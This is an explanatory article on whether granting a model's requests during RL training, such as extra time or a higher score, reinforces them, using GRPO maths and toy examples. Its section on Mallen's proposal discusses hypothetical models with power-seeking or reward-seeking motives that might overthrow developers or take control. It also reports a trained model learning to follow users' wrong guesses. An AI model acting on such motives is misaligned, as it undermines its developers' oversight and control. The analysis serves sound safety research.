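# Does granting an AI model's request during reinforcement learning reinforce the request?

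## Requests, grants and rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks often take many steps and involve tools and time limits, so the model may ask for more time, another tool, or permission to stop. The developer can choose whether to grant these requests.

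Suppose a coding model has thirty minutes to fix a bug in a software repository. After twenty-five minutes, it has found the bug but not finished fixing it, and it writes that it needs ten more minutes. The program running the task extends the limit. The model finishes the fix, and hidden tests run on the repaired code. Every test passes, so the attempt scores 1. If any test had failed, it would have scored 0.

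Four separate events occur when a model's request is granted and its attempt is rewarded. First, the model makes the request. Second, the environment, meaning the program that runs the task and responds to the model, grants it. Third, the tests give the attempt a reward, which is the number that training assigns and need not match anything the model wants. Fourth, the training code subtracts a reference value from the reward to get an advantage, which determines how the update changes the model. A model can ask for ten minutes, get them and score 1, and the update may still leave its tendency to ask unchanged.

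### Policies, rollouts and groups

Training treats the model as a policy, meaning a set of probabilities over what it writes or does next, given everything in its context so far. The request rate, p, is the policy's probability of asking for more time on the bug-fixing prompt. Saying that training reinforced the request means only that p went up, not that anything pleasant happened to the model.

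A rollout (older papers say "episode") is one sampled attempt, from prompt to end. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines it for agents, which are models that act through tools over several turns. At each turn the policy emits an action, such as a block of code, and the environment returns an observation, such as the code's output. The rollout ends when the agent signals that it has finished or runs out of turns. Tests then check the state of the environment and assign a reward of 0 or 1, whatever form the rollout took. Because the tests run on the repository and not on the conversation, a request, such as one for time, can affect the reward only by changing the code.

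Because the policy is random, the same prompt produces different rollouts, and the model may ask for time in some but not others. A group is a set of rollouts sampled from one prompt and compared with one another.

### The policy-gradient update

The update rule is older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of algorithms called REINFORCE, in which each weight w of a network changes after each trial by

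Δw = α (r − b) ∂ln g/∂w

Here r is the reward, b is the baseline, α is a small positive learning rate, and g is the probability the network gave to the output it produced. The derivative ∂ln g/∂w gives the direction to move the weight to make that output more probable. If the advantage, r − b, is positive, the weight moves in that direction. If it is negative, the weight moves in the opposite direction, and if it is zero, the weight does not change. Methods that change the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to their advantage are called policy-gradient methods.

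Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases expected reward, provided the baseline does not depend on the output being judged. Subtracting such a baseline therefore does not change the average direction of training, but a good one reduces the noise in individual updates.

Williams's simplest worked case happens to fit a request rather well. It is a unit with a yes-or-no output, where "yes" has probability p, and for the standard (logistic) version the derivative comes to (1 − p) when the output is yes and −p when it is no, times the unit's input. Let "yes" stand for asking, set the input to 1, and suppose p is 0.2 and the baseline is 0.5. Leaving out the learning rate:

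| What happened | Reward | Advantage | Change in the weight toward asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, tests passed | 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Asked, tests failed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Did not ask, tests passed | 1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Did not ask, tests failed | 0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

Rollouts without a request also change how likely the model is to ask. Asking becomes slightly less likely when the model succeeds in these rollouts and slightly more likely when it fails. Averaged over many rollouts, with and without requests, the changes amount to a covariance between asking and reward. The formula has no term for whether anyone granted the request.

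A real rollout consists of thousands of small choices with one score at the end. Williams's rule for this case adds up the derivatives for all the steps and multiplies the total by the same r − b. In a language model, the steps are tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model writes one at a time.

### GRPO

The remaining choice is the baseline. An earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network and uses the average reward of the group instead. For rollout i in a group of G,

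A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 outputs per question. Four are enough to show how the pieces come apart. Suppose the environment grants some requests for time and refuses others:

| Rollout | Asked? | Granted? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | +1 |
| B | yes | yes | 0 | −1 |
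| C | yes | no | 1 | +1 |
| D | no | – | 0 | −1 |

The rewards' mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The update makes the text of rollout C more likely, including a request that the environment refused, and makes the text of rollout B less likely, including a request that the environment granted. If all four rollouts had passed, each reward would equal the mean and each advantage would be zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero).

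Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO step by step as REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. They show that the advantages within a group, before any rescaling, always sum to zero, and that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The sentence asking for ten minutes in rollout A therefore gets the same +1 as the line of code that fixed the bug, whether or not the ten minutes helped. A single update cannot separate a helpful request from a useless one that happened to be in a good rollout, and only a pattern across many rollouts can.

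The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which strictly breaks Williams's condition, but this only shrinks the average update by a factor of (G − 1)/G. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and that GRPO's further division by response length reduces the penalty on long failures. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. Neither division changes the sign of any rollout's advantage, but a request for more time tends to make rollouts longer, so the division by length could affect how strongly such requests are reinforced or discouraged.

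### Which words the update touches

The rollout also contains text that the model did not write, including the message that grants the extra time. Reinforcement learning on agents normally leaves that text out of the update. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, sets a mask to 1 over the model's own tokens and 0 over everything the environment returned, and computes the loss only where the mask is 1. The model can still see the returned text, so later turns can depend on it. *Selective Rollout* (2026) masks in the same way, both to avoid training the model to predict the environment's messages and to prevent the large gradient spikes that unexpected messages would otherwise cause.

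So in the bug-fixing case, the update acts on the request and the code but not on the words "you have ten more minutes". Those words still affect what the model does next, and so may affect the reward. The update skips them only if the mask is correct, and masks are sometimes wrong. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, devotes a chapter to a masking bug in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example transcripts.

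### Why a developer would grant requests

Developers have already begun to act on models' requests. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* describes how Anthropic interviewed one of its models and carried out suggestions from the interview, including help for users attached to a model facing retirement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the most developed argument for doing this as policy in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published on 10 March 2026.

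Training may leave a model with preferences nobody intended, including some that are very easy to satisfy. Mallen thinks the most likely one is a desire for a high score from the grader. If the model can get what it wants only by deceiving its developers, the developers have needlessly made it an opponent. Mallen compares such preferences to hunger, which good people feel too, but which will drive almost anyone to steal if they have no honest way to eat.

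Several of the reasons concern control. A model that already gets what it wants has less to gain and more to lose by overthrowing its developers, and an adversary has less to offer it in exchange for its help. The model also has a continuing incentive to act safely, because developers will stop giving it what it wants if they notice dangerous behaviour. Other reasons concern honesty and trust. A model that expects fair treatment has less reason to hide its odd motives, and how developers treat models now sets a precedent for later dealings. Mallen also hopes that a satisfied desire will influence the model less, much as a person who has eaten stops thinking about food, so that better motives guide its work on tasks humans cannot easily check. Developers may also have a moral obligation to give the model what it wants.

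Developers should compensate the model only "as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously", and only if doing so neither makes the model much less useful nor risks making its goals more ambitious. They choose an amount that the model values about as much as a near-certain chance, say 99%, of getting whatever it wants most among the things that are easy to provide. In deployment, they give the model that amount whenever it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a bonus for good work.

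Mallen describes several ways this could go wrong. A satisfied model might try less hard. Developers can test for this and perhaps train it away, though the training might make the model harder to satisfy. The model might also not believe that the payment will arrive. Worst, it might have a second, more dangerous set of goals. Mallen gives the example of a model whose motivations are 90% easily satisfied and 10% power-seeking. Satisfying the first set leaves something close to a model that only seeks power, though one unusually afraid of getting caught. Even a superintelligent model with only easily satisfied desires might take control.

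Finding out what the model wants may be the hardest part. Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, offering it a choice between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of getting whatever it most wanted that was easy to grant. Claude mostly denied having such preferences. It reluctantly took the donation in one sample and, by Mallen's account, declined to choose in the other. Two samples are weak evidence about Claude, but they show that asking a model directly can fail to establish what it wants.

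### The worry about training

In Mallen's main example, the model gets its reward at deployment. Developers compute an update using the promised reward of 1 but never apply it to the deployed model, so the reward cannot teach that model anything. The problem arises when developers also give such rewards during training, where updates do change the model. A dog that gets scraps at the table will beg at the next meal. By the same reasoning, a model that gets its ten minutes during training will learn to ask for ten minutes, then perhaps for twenty, and eventually its requests will reflect what worked in training more than what it wants.

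Mallen does not list that worry among the drawbacks. Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, raised a related one in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He gave naively agreeing to whatever models request as an example of welfare conflicting with safety. But he was discussing whether giving in is wise, not what the update reinforces.

If granting a request during training reinforces requesting, then granting requests is self-defeating, because the model learns to ask for more. If it doesn't, developers who refuse requests for fear of reinforcing them give up the benefits of granting them and gain nothing. The comparison with a begging dog doesn't settle the question, because the scrap the dog gets is itself the reinforcer. In policy-gradient training, the reinforcer is the advantage. Granting a model ten more minutes is not itself an advantage, but it may well produce one, because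 a model with more time may pass tests that it would otherwise have failed.

Someone judging a particular training run can start with the checks that take the least work. The first is to calculate the net change an update makes to the model's tendency to request, based on how often the model asks and how reward differs between rollouts with and without the request. The second is to trace how the grant affects reward, since extra time on a coding task may affect it very differently from a kind word at the end. The third is to inspect the baseline, masks and divisions the code uses, along with any other training stage that uses the same transcripts, because supervised fine-tuning on a transcript that contains a request has no baseline to subtract. Measuring the request rate comes last because it takes the most work, and a change in the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which way the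 update should have pushed it.

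## Calculating which way an update pushes a request

For a given prompt, the calculation needs three numbers: how often the model asks, the average reward of the rollouts that ask, and the average reward of the rollouts that don't. Go back to the bug-fixing model at minute twenty-five, and treat asking for ten more minutes as one yes-or-no choice that it makes at that moment. Let y be 1 in a rollout that asks and 0 in one that doesn't. The request rate p depends on a single adjustable number, θ, through the logistic function:

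p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, the model asks half the time. At 2.2 it asks 90% of the time, and at 4.6, 99%. Raising θ always raises p, so an update reinforces the request exactly when it raises θ. The push is the change in θ before it is multiplied by the learning rate.

This is a simplification, because a real model has billions of weights, no single one of which controls whether it makes a request, and it can place the request at different points in the text. It is still enough to show what the direction of the push depends on.

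### The expected push

With y equal to 1 or 0, the derivative in Williams's yes-or-no case is simply y − p. A rollout with reward r and baseline b therefore pushes θ by

(r − b)(y − p)

Now average over many rollouts, writing E for the average:

E[(r − b)(y − p)] = E[r(y − p)] − b·E[y − p]

The model asks in a fraction p of its rollouts, so y averages p and the last term is zero. The baseline drops out, provided it doesn't depend on whether the model asked in this rollout. The remainder is E[ry] − E[r]·E[y], the covariance of reward and requesting.

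To put the covariance in a usable form, let m₁ be the mean reward of rollouts that ask and m₀ the mean reward of rollouts that don't. Then E[ry] is p·m₁, and the mean reward overall is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Substituting both gives

expected push = p·m₁ − p·[p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

We can check the formula with the earlier example, where p = 0.2 and the baseline is 0.5. Suppose the tests pass in 70% of rollouts with the request and 50% of those without it. A rollout with the request moves θ by +0.4 if the tests pass and −0.4 if they fail, which averages to +0.16. A rollout without it moves θ by −0.1 if the tests pass and +0.1 if they fail, which averages to zero. Since a fifth of rollouts contain the request, the overall average is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. The formula also gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032.

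The direction of the push depends only on the sign of m₁ − m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so it affects only the size of the push. It peaks at 0.25 when the model asks half the time and shrinks towards zero when the model almost always or almost never asks. Granting the request can change the direction only by changing the rewards.

The same result follows from a more general rule for models that choose among many options. These models usually give each option a score, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The logistic function is the two-option case of softmax. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves that the expected update to an option's logit equals the option's probability times its advantage. Here the advantage of asking, compared with the model's average behaviour, is (1 −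 p)(m₁ − m₀). Multiplying by p gives the formula above.

For small updates, the request rate changes by roughly p(1 − p) times the change in θ. The expected push on θ already includes a factor of p(1 − p), so the factor enters twice. If p is 0.5 and requesters score 0.2 higher on average, the expected push on θ is 0.05 and the request rate rises by about 0.0125 times the learning rate.

### Three groups of eight

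In practice GRPO never sees the true averages, only one group of rollouts and its mean reward. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which never changes the direction, the push from a group of G rollouts is

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ(yᵢ − p) = (1/G) Σ Aᵢyᵢ − (p/G) Σ Aᵢ

The advantages in a group sum to zero, as Mishra and colleagues proved, so the second term vanishes. In the first term, yᵢ is 1 for every rollout that asked and 0 for the rest. So

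push = (sum of the requesters' advantages) / G

Anyone with the training logs can calculate this by hand without knowing p. The result equals the earlier formula with the group's own figures put in: the fraction that asked, times the fraction that didn't, times the difference in their mean rewards.

The group-mean baseline multiplies the average push by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) also derives this factor. With groups of eight, the average push is seven-eighths of the covariance, so an expected push of 0.05 becomes 0.044.

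Here are three groups of eight attempts at the bug fix. The environment grants every request, and rewards are 1 or 0 as before.

| Group | Requesters that passed | Others that passed | Sum of requesters' advantages | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | −1.125 | −0.14 |
| (b) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | +0.875 | +0.11 |
| (c) | 5 of 8 | none in the group | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight rollouts in each group pass, so the mean reward is always 0.625. Each pass has an advantage of +0.375 and each failure has an advantage of −0.625. The three groups have the same eight advantages and differ only in which rollouts made the request.

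In group (a), two requesters passed and three failed, so their advantages sum to 2 × 0.375 − 3 × 0.625 = −1.125. Dividing by eight gives −0.14. The −1.125 already includes the push against asking from the three rollouts that passed without asking. The requesters contribute −1.125 × (1 − p) and the other three contribute −1.125 × p, which add up to −1.125 for any value of p.

Suppose the model's request rate was 62.5% and the learning rate is 0.1 (far larger than a real one, but θ is a toy parameter). The update lowers θ by 0.014, which reduces the request rate to about 62.2%, even though every request for time was granted.

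In group (b), the update pushes the other way. Four requesters passed and one failed, so the sum is 4 × 0.375 − 0.625 = +0.875, and the push is +0.11.

### A request in every rollout

The claim that a request granted every time "earns zero advantage" is wrong in two ways about group (c), the case people have in mind.

Each rollout has its own advantage, and none of the eight advantages in group (c) is zero. The update makes the text of the five successful fixes more likely and the text of the three failed ones less likely. Only the request appears in all eight rollouts, so it gets +1.875 from those that passed and −1.875 from those that failed, which cancel. When every rollout gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and the update doesn't make any of the text in the rollouts more or less likely.

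The claim also identifies the wrong condition. The pushes in (c) cancel because every rollout made the request, and they would also cancel if the environment had refused all eight requests. The environment granted every request in groups (a) and (b) too, but the update pushed the request down in one group and up in the other.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*. For any feature of the rollouts, the net update along that feature is the covariance between the advantages and how strongly each rollout has the feature. A feature that is equally common in good and bad rollouts therefore cancels out. For example, a request cancels out if all eight rollouts make it, or if half of the successes and half of the failures do.

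This calculation has an exact version for text at the start of a rollout. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when rollouts in a group begin with identical tokens, GRPO treats the shared opening as if it had its own reward, equal to the mean reward of the rollouts that share it. The update makes the opening more likely if that mean is above the group's mean and less likely if it is below, and the push grows with the number of rollouts that share the opening. Group (a) fits this pattern, since its five requesters average 0.225 below the group mean, which gives a total of −1.125.

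In Sullivan and Koller's worked example, three of six rollouts share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each score 0.5. The mean score for the shared opening is 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42, so the update makes that opening less likely even though the best rollout in the group began with it.

They also tested how much damage this can do. GPT-2-small, a small language model, chose left or right four times in a row. One path scored 1, every other path with the same first step scored −1, and all remaining paths scored 0.7. Over five runs, models trained with GRPO produced the best path early in training, but none of their attempts in the last 50 steps took it. When they divided each shared opening's push by the number of rollouts sharing it, 75% of attempts in the last 50 steps took the best path.

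The environment was built to be hostile, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary training. But a request could be in the same position as that first step. If asking for time occasionally leads to the best possible fix but otherwise leads to a bad one, training can remove the request before the model learns to use the time well.

### When low rewards count against a granted request

In three rollouts in group (a), the model asked for time, got it and failed. Each of these rollouts pushed against asking. Failures like these produce a net push against the request only if two conditions hold.

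A rollout pushes against the request it contains only if its reward is below the baseline. A failed fix scores 0, but if all eight rollouts fail, the baseline is also 0 and they have no effect. With graded rewards, a score of 0.6 is low in a group that averages 0.8 and high in a group that averages 0.4, so a developer cannot tell from a single score which way a rollout will push.

For an update to discourage the request, the request also has to be more common among the low-reward rollouts than among the high-reward ones. In group (a), all three failures contained a request, compared with two of the five successes. In one of the three failures in group (b), the model asked for ten minutes and got them, and that rollout too contributed −0.625. But it was the only failure in (b) with a request, while four of the five successes had one, and their positive contributions outweighed it.

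When rewards are only 0 or 1, that comparison is enough to determine the direction of the push. With graded rewards, the distances from the baseline also matter. For example, four rollouts that score 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.55. If the ones scoring 0.6 and 0.1 made the request, requests are equally common above and below the mean. But the advantages of those two rollouts are +0.05 and −0.45, so the push, averaged over all four rollouts, is −0.10.

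The push is negative exactly when the group contains rollouts both with and without the request and those with it have the lower mean reward, whatever the reason. A model that mostly asks for more time when it is already stuck will produce groups like (a), even if the extra time helps every rollout that gets it.

A single group, such as (a) or (b), is also weak evidence about the direction of training. Suppose half of all rollouts ask, half succeed, and asking is unrelated to success. In groups of eight, the push then averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. That is larger than the average push of 0.044 in groups of the same size when asking is associated with a 0.2 higher reward. Even in this simple example, it would take roughly fifteen groups to distinguish such an effect from chance.

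### The covariance in trained models

The derivation predicts that training can spread a behaviour that the reward doesn't target, if the behaviour tends to occur in successful rollouts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied this effect in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They call any measurable property of the model's output a trait, and they call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes it without the reward targeting it. They compare hitchhikers to the floppy ears and spotted coats that developed in silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness.

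Their central formula is the Price equation, which the evolutionary theorist George Price published in 1970. For a trait that anyone can read off the text, it says

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the trait score of an output and ω is the output's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Set s to 1 for outputs that contain a request and 0 for the rest, and the left-hand side is the change in the request rate. The full equation has a second term, for traits whose score can change while the text stays the same, such as a pattern in the model's internal activity. A piece of text either contains a request or doesn't, so for requests that term is zero.

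This differs from the covariance derived above because ω measures the effect of the update, while reward is what drove it. The Price equation holds for any update, but applying it requires the updated model, so it can account for a change only after it has happened. The covariance with reward can be calculated beforehand, but it depends on the one-dial simplification.

Soubki and colleagues ran their cleanest test of the link with reward on a lookup table instead of a language model. The table had 512 prompts with sixteen possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of reward, plus a yes-or-no mark that had no effect on reward. The researchers varied how strongly the mark correlated with quality, then trained with GRPO in groups of eight for 2,000 updates. The mark became more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality,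 although the rewards were identical in every condition. When no answer carried the mark, training could not change how common it was.

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a user's guess at the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Following the guess stands in for the request here, since it isn't part of the reward rule. The guesses were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, with three training runs per condition. After training, they measured how much a wrong guess could influence the model's answer.

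When guesses were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong guesses had almost no influence at the end of training. The formula predicts roughly this, since following such guesses is no better than picking one of four options at random, which is right 25% of the time. With better guesses, some models ended up following almost every wrong one. This happened in one of three runs at 50% accuracy, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%.

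The other runs probably went differently because the models learned the arithmetic, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. At 90%, following the guess is an excellent strategy for a model that can't do the arithmetic. But a model can learn it, since a control group trained without guesses reached 99% accuracy. Once it does, following the guess no longer earns more than ignoring it, and m₁ − m₀ shrinks or turns negative. The covariance at the start of training determines the direction of the first updates, but doesn't necessarily determine where the model ends up.

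A third experiment gave a similar result. The researchers tracked fifteen internal features of a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on grade-school maths problems. At the start, five features were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. Over 20 updates, the first group generally rose, the second generally fell and the third mostly stayed near where it began. Most of the movement happened within the first three to five updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

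In the language-model runs, the Price estimates also matched the measured changes closely, to within 0.016 on average at the end of the arithmetic experiment. This shows that a few hundred prompts are enough to estimate the terms of the Price equation. It is a weak test of the theory, because the equation is true by definition. Better evidence for the reward covariance is that behaviours became more or less common depending on whether they went with reward. For a request, m₁ − m₀ should be recalculated as training goes on.

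### When nearly every rollout asks

Suppose rollouts that ask score 0.2 higher on average than rollouts that don't. If the model asks half the time, the expected push is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If it asks 99% of the time, the expected push is 0.0099 × 0.2, or about 0.002, which is about 25 times smaller. The request rate changes about 640 times more slowly, because converting a change in θ into a change in the rate multiplies by p(1 − p) again.

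Part of the reason is that a rollout barely changes θ when it makes a choice that was already nearly certain. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the same 1 − p rule for choices among any number of options. Under this rule, a rollout that asks at p = 0.99 moves θ by only 0.01 times its advantage, while a rollout that doesn't ask moves θ by 0.99 times its advantage, in the opposite direction. Almost all the learning about the request therefore has to come from the rare rollouts without it.

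All eight rollouts ask in about 92% of groups (0.99 to the eighth power), and each of those groups is a version of group (c). With 64 rollouts per group, the number the DeepSeekMath team used, all of them would still ask in 53% of groups. Larger groups barely change the average push per rollout, although they make it steadier.

In nearly all of the other groups of eight, exactly one rollout doesn't ask, and the push is the negative of that rollout's advantage, divided by eight. If that rollout passes while four of the seven requesters pass, the push is −0.05. If it fails while five of the seven pass, the push is +0.08. So the average of 0.002 comes from long stretches with no push on the request and an occasional push of ordinary size. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes the general problem that a policy that nearly always makes the same choice rarely samples the alternative that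 could move it away, however poor its usual choice is.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that a group has mixed rewards, and so changes the model, but contains no example of some rare kind of success. Suppose 99% of rollouts ask for time, and asking lowers the pass rate from 70% to 50%. Successes without a request then make up 0.7% of all rollouts. By the formula, about 94% of groups of eight will change the model without containing one of these successes. The model keeps learning to fix bugs, but few of its updates include a successful fix that didn't start with a request for time.

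Training would move away from a near-certain choice slowly even if it computed the exact average update at every step instead of estimating it from samples, because the average update itself contains the factor p(1 − p). If the reward difference against the request is constant, lowering p from 0.99 to 0.9 takes about 88% of the time needed to lower it from 0.99 to 0.5. Reaching 0.5 from 0.999 takes about nine times as long as reaching it from 0.99.

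Policy gradient can get stuck for much longer when there are three or more options. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation in which it spent about 8 million iterations near a choice that was not the best one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains why. When a model nearly always picks a mediocre option, occasionally picking a terrible one lowers the average reward below the mediocre option's reward. The mediocre option's logit then grows faster than that of the best option, which the model almost never tries. In the paper's three-option example, the rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model began with 94% of its probability on the worst option. Ordinary policy gradient took more than 7,000 iterations to escape the trap. This can't happen when a model only chooses between asking and not asking,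 but it can when the model can ask for time, ask for a tool or give up.

Penalising the request looks like the obvious remedy, and Soubki and colleagues suggest it for unwanted traits in general. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every rollout that asks changes the expected push to

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀ − λ)

At p = 0.5, a penalty of 0.3 changes the push from +0.05 to −0.025, and the request starts to become less frequent. At p = 0.99, even a penalty of 1, equal to the full reward for fixing the bug, gives an expected push of only −0.008. All eight rollouts make the request in 92% of groups, and there the penalty lowers every reward equally, so subtracting the mean removes it.

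So a request that the model makes in almost every rollout is hard to strengthen with reward or remove with punishment. A developer who grants it has little reason to worry about reinforcing it on that prompt, though updates on other prompts can still change how often the model makes it, because they change the same weights. If earlier training raised the request's rate to 99%, the rate will probably stay near there.

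The same arithmetic applies when requests are rare. If the model asks in 1% of rollouts, 92% of groups contain no request, and granting the rare one changes little on average. But if asking goes with higher reward, the push grows as requests become more common, and is largest when the model asks half the time. The request rate can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

Training away a request that the model makes in almost every rollout requires more rollouts without the request. *Beyond variance reduction* proposes sampling from a separate policy that gives every choice a reasonable chance, so that the alternative keeps appearing in the data. Mei and Osband instead change the update to give more weight to choices that were both unlikely and better than average. Their method escaped much faster from the same bad starting point. They tested it on small choice problems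 and a digit-recognition task, and it is unclear how well it would work on a habit in a language model.

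## Working out whether granting the request changes the reward

In the formula p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), a grant can matter only by changing m₁, the mean reward of rollouts that ask, or m₀, the mean reward of rollouts that don't. When the environment gives the benefit only to rollouts that ask, the difference has three parts:

m₁ − m₀ = s + g − c

Here s is selection, meaning how much higher or lower the rollouts in which the model asks would have scored than the others if it had never asked. The grant raises their reward by g, and asking lowers it by c, for example because writing the message takes time.

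Selection can outweigh the benefit of granting a request. Suppose the bug-fixing model asks for ten extra minutes mostly when it is stuck. Its stuck rollouts would pass 30% of the time without the extra minutes and 45% with them, while the rest pass 50% of the time. Then s is −0.20, g is +0.15 and c is about zero, so m₁ − m₀ is −0.05. Training makes the request less common even though the extra time helped. If the environment had refused every request, the difference would have been −0.20 and the push against asking would have been four times as strong.

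The request therefore becomes more common when s + g − c is positive, but the sign of g alone determines whether granting it makes it more common than refusing it would. Developers who worry that granting requests will reinforce them are usually thinking of g, but a graph of the request rate shows the combined effect of all three terms.

### How a grant reaches the reward

In these cases the model asks half the time, rollouts without a request average 0.5, and s and c are zero.

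| What the developer grants | Effect on the requesters' reward | m₁ | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Pass rate rises from 50% to 70% | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| Ten minutes, with a charge for time | Pass rate rises to 55%, minus 0.10 for the time | 0.45 | −0.0125 |
| Permission to stop | The tests fail | 0 | −0.125 |
| A thank-you after the tests have run | None | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nothing, but the grader likes the wording | Plus 0.05 | 0.55 | +0.0125 |
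| A higher score | Plus 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.05 |

Granting a useful request can still lower the reward if the developer subtracts a penalty for it. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as the accuracy of the answer minus α for every clarifying question and β for every word of the answer. If a question raises expected accuracy by δ, asking scores higher than answering directly whenever δ is greater than α. The same comparison works for a request for time, with a penalty per minute instead of α.

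For permission to stop, the result depends on how failure is scored. If a failed fix and an abandoned one both score 0, stopping never scores higher than trying, and it scores the same on a task the model always fails. Suppose instead that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abandoned task 0. A model that would succeed 30% of the time averages −0.4 if it continues, so granting its request to stop reinforces the request, with a push of +0.1. Some training code drops unfinished rollouts from the comparison. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026), for example, drops rollouts that exceed the turn limit. If the code treats stopped rollouts the same way, a granted stop produces no push on the request.

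Thanking the model after the tests have run cannot change the score, and neither can promising to pass its complaint on to staff. Granting such a request leaves the push at s − c, which need not be zero. For example, if the model complains mostly on hard tasks, training makes complaints less common whether or not anyone acts on them.

The wording of a request doesn't affect the result of hidden tests, but it may affect the score from a grader that reads the transcript. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains a model to write clarifying questions and gives +0.3 to a question that differs enough from the user's original question and −0.3 to one that nearly repeats it. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a language model to judge the quality of clarifying questions, and in one version the judge is the model being trained. A score for wording affects the rollout's reward even if nobody answers the question. If every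 rollout in a group includes a request, though, the score can only favour some wordings over others.

Only the case in the last row of the table is really like the dog begging for food. If the model asks for a higher score and the developer adds 0.2 to its training reward, the thing it asked for is itself the reinforcer, and g is 0.2 by definition.

### Granting on request, to everyone or never

So far only rollouts that asked have received anything. A developer could also give the benefit to every rollout, or to none. Suppose ten more minutes raise any rollout's pass rate from 50% to 70%, and writing the request takes enough time to lower it by 2 points. With the model asking half the time:

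| Policy | Rollouts that ask | Rollouts that don't | Difference | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant on request | 0.68 | 0.50 | +0.18 | +0.045 |
| Grant to all | 0.68 | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Never grant | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.02 | −0.005 |

Giving the requested time to every attempt, whether or not the model asks, has the same effect on the request as never giving it. In both cases, asking only lowers the reward, so training slowly discourages the request.

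The same thing happens with a bonus added directly to the reward. Take four rollouts, two with a request and two without, where one of each pair passes. The columns show each rollout's advantage before any division by the standard deviation:

| Rollout | No bonus | +0.2 for all | +0.2 for requesters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, passed | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Asked, failed | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
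| Did not ask, passed | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Did not ask, failed | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Giving all four a bonus of 0.2 also raises the group mean by 0.2, so subtracting the mean cancels the bonus. If only the requesters get the bonus, the mean rises by 0.1, their advantages sum to +0.2, and the push is +0.05.

Unlike a fixed bonus, extra time may help some rollouts more than others. In the earlier example, it raised the pass rate of stuck rollouts from 30% to 45%. Suppose it would raise the others from 50% to 55%. The difference between the rollouts that ask and the others is then −0.20 if nobody gets the time, −0.10 if everyone does and −0.05 if only the requesters do. Granting the time to all still pushes against asking, but less than refusing does, because the rollouts that ask gain more from it.

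A developer who wants to provide something without reinforcing requests for it can therefore reasonably give it to every rollout. This works only for things the developer already knows the model may want. If asking lowers the reward at all, training also gradually removes the requests from which the developer could have learned what else the model wants.

### A model that wants a high reward

Of Mallen's examples of easily satisfied preferences, the most likely is a desire for a high score. The obvious way to satisfy it during training is to give every rollout a reward of 1. All the advantages are then zero, so the update doesn't reinforce the desire, but it doesn't reinforce good bug fixes either.

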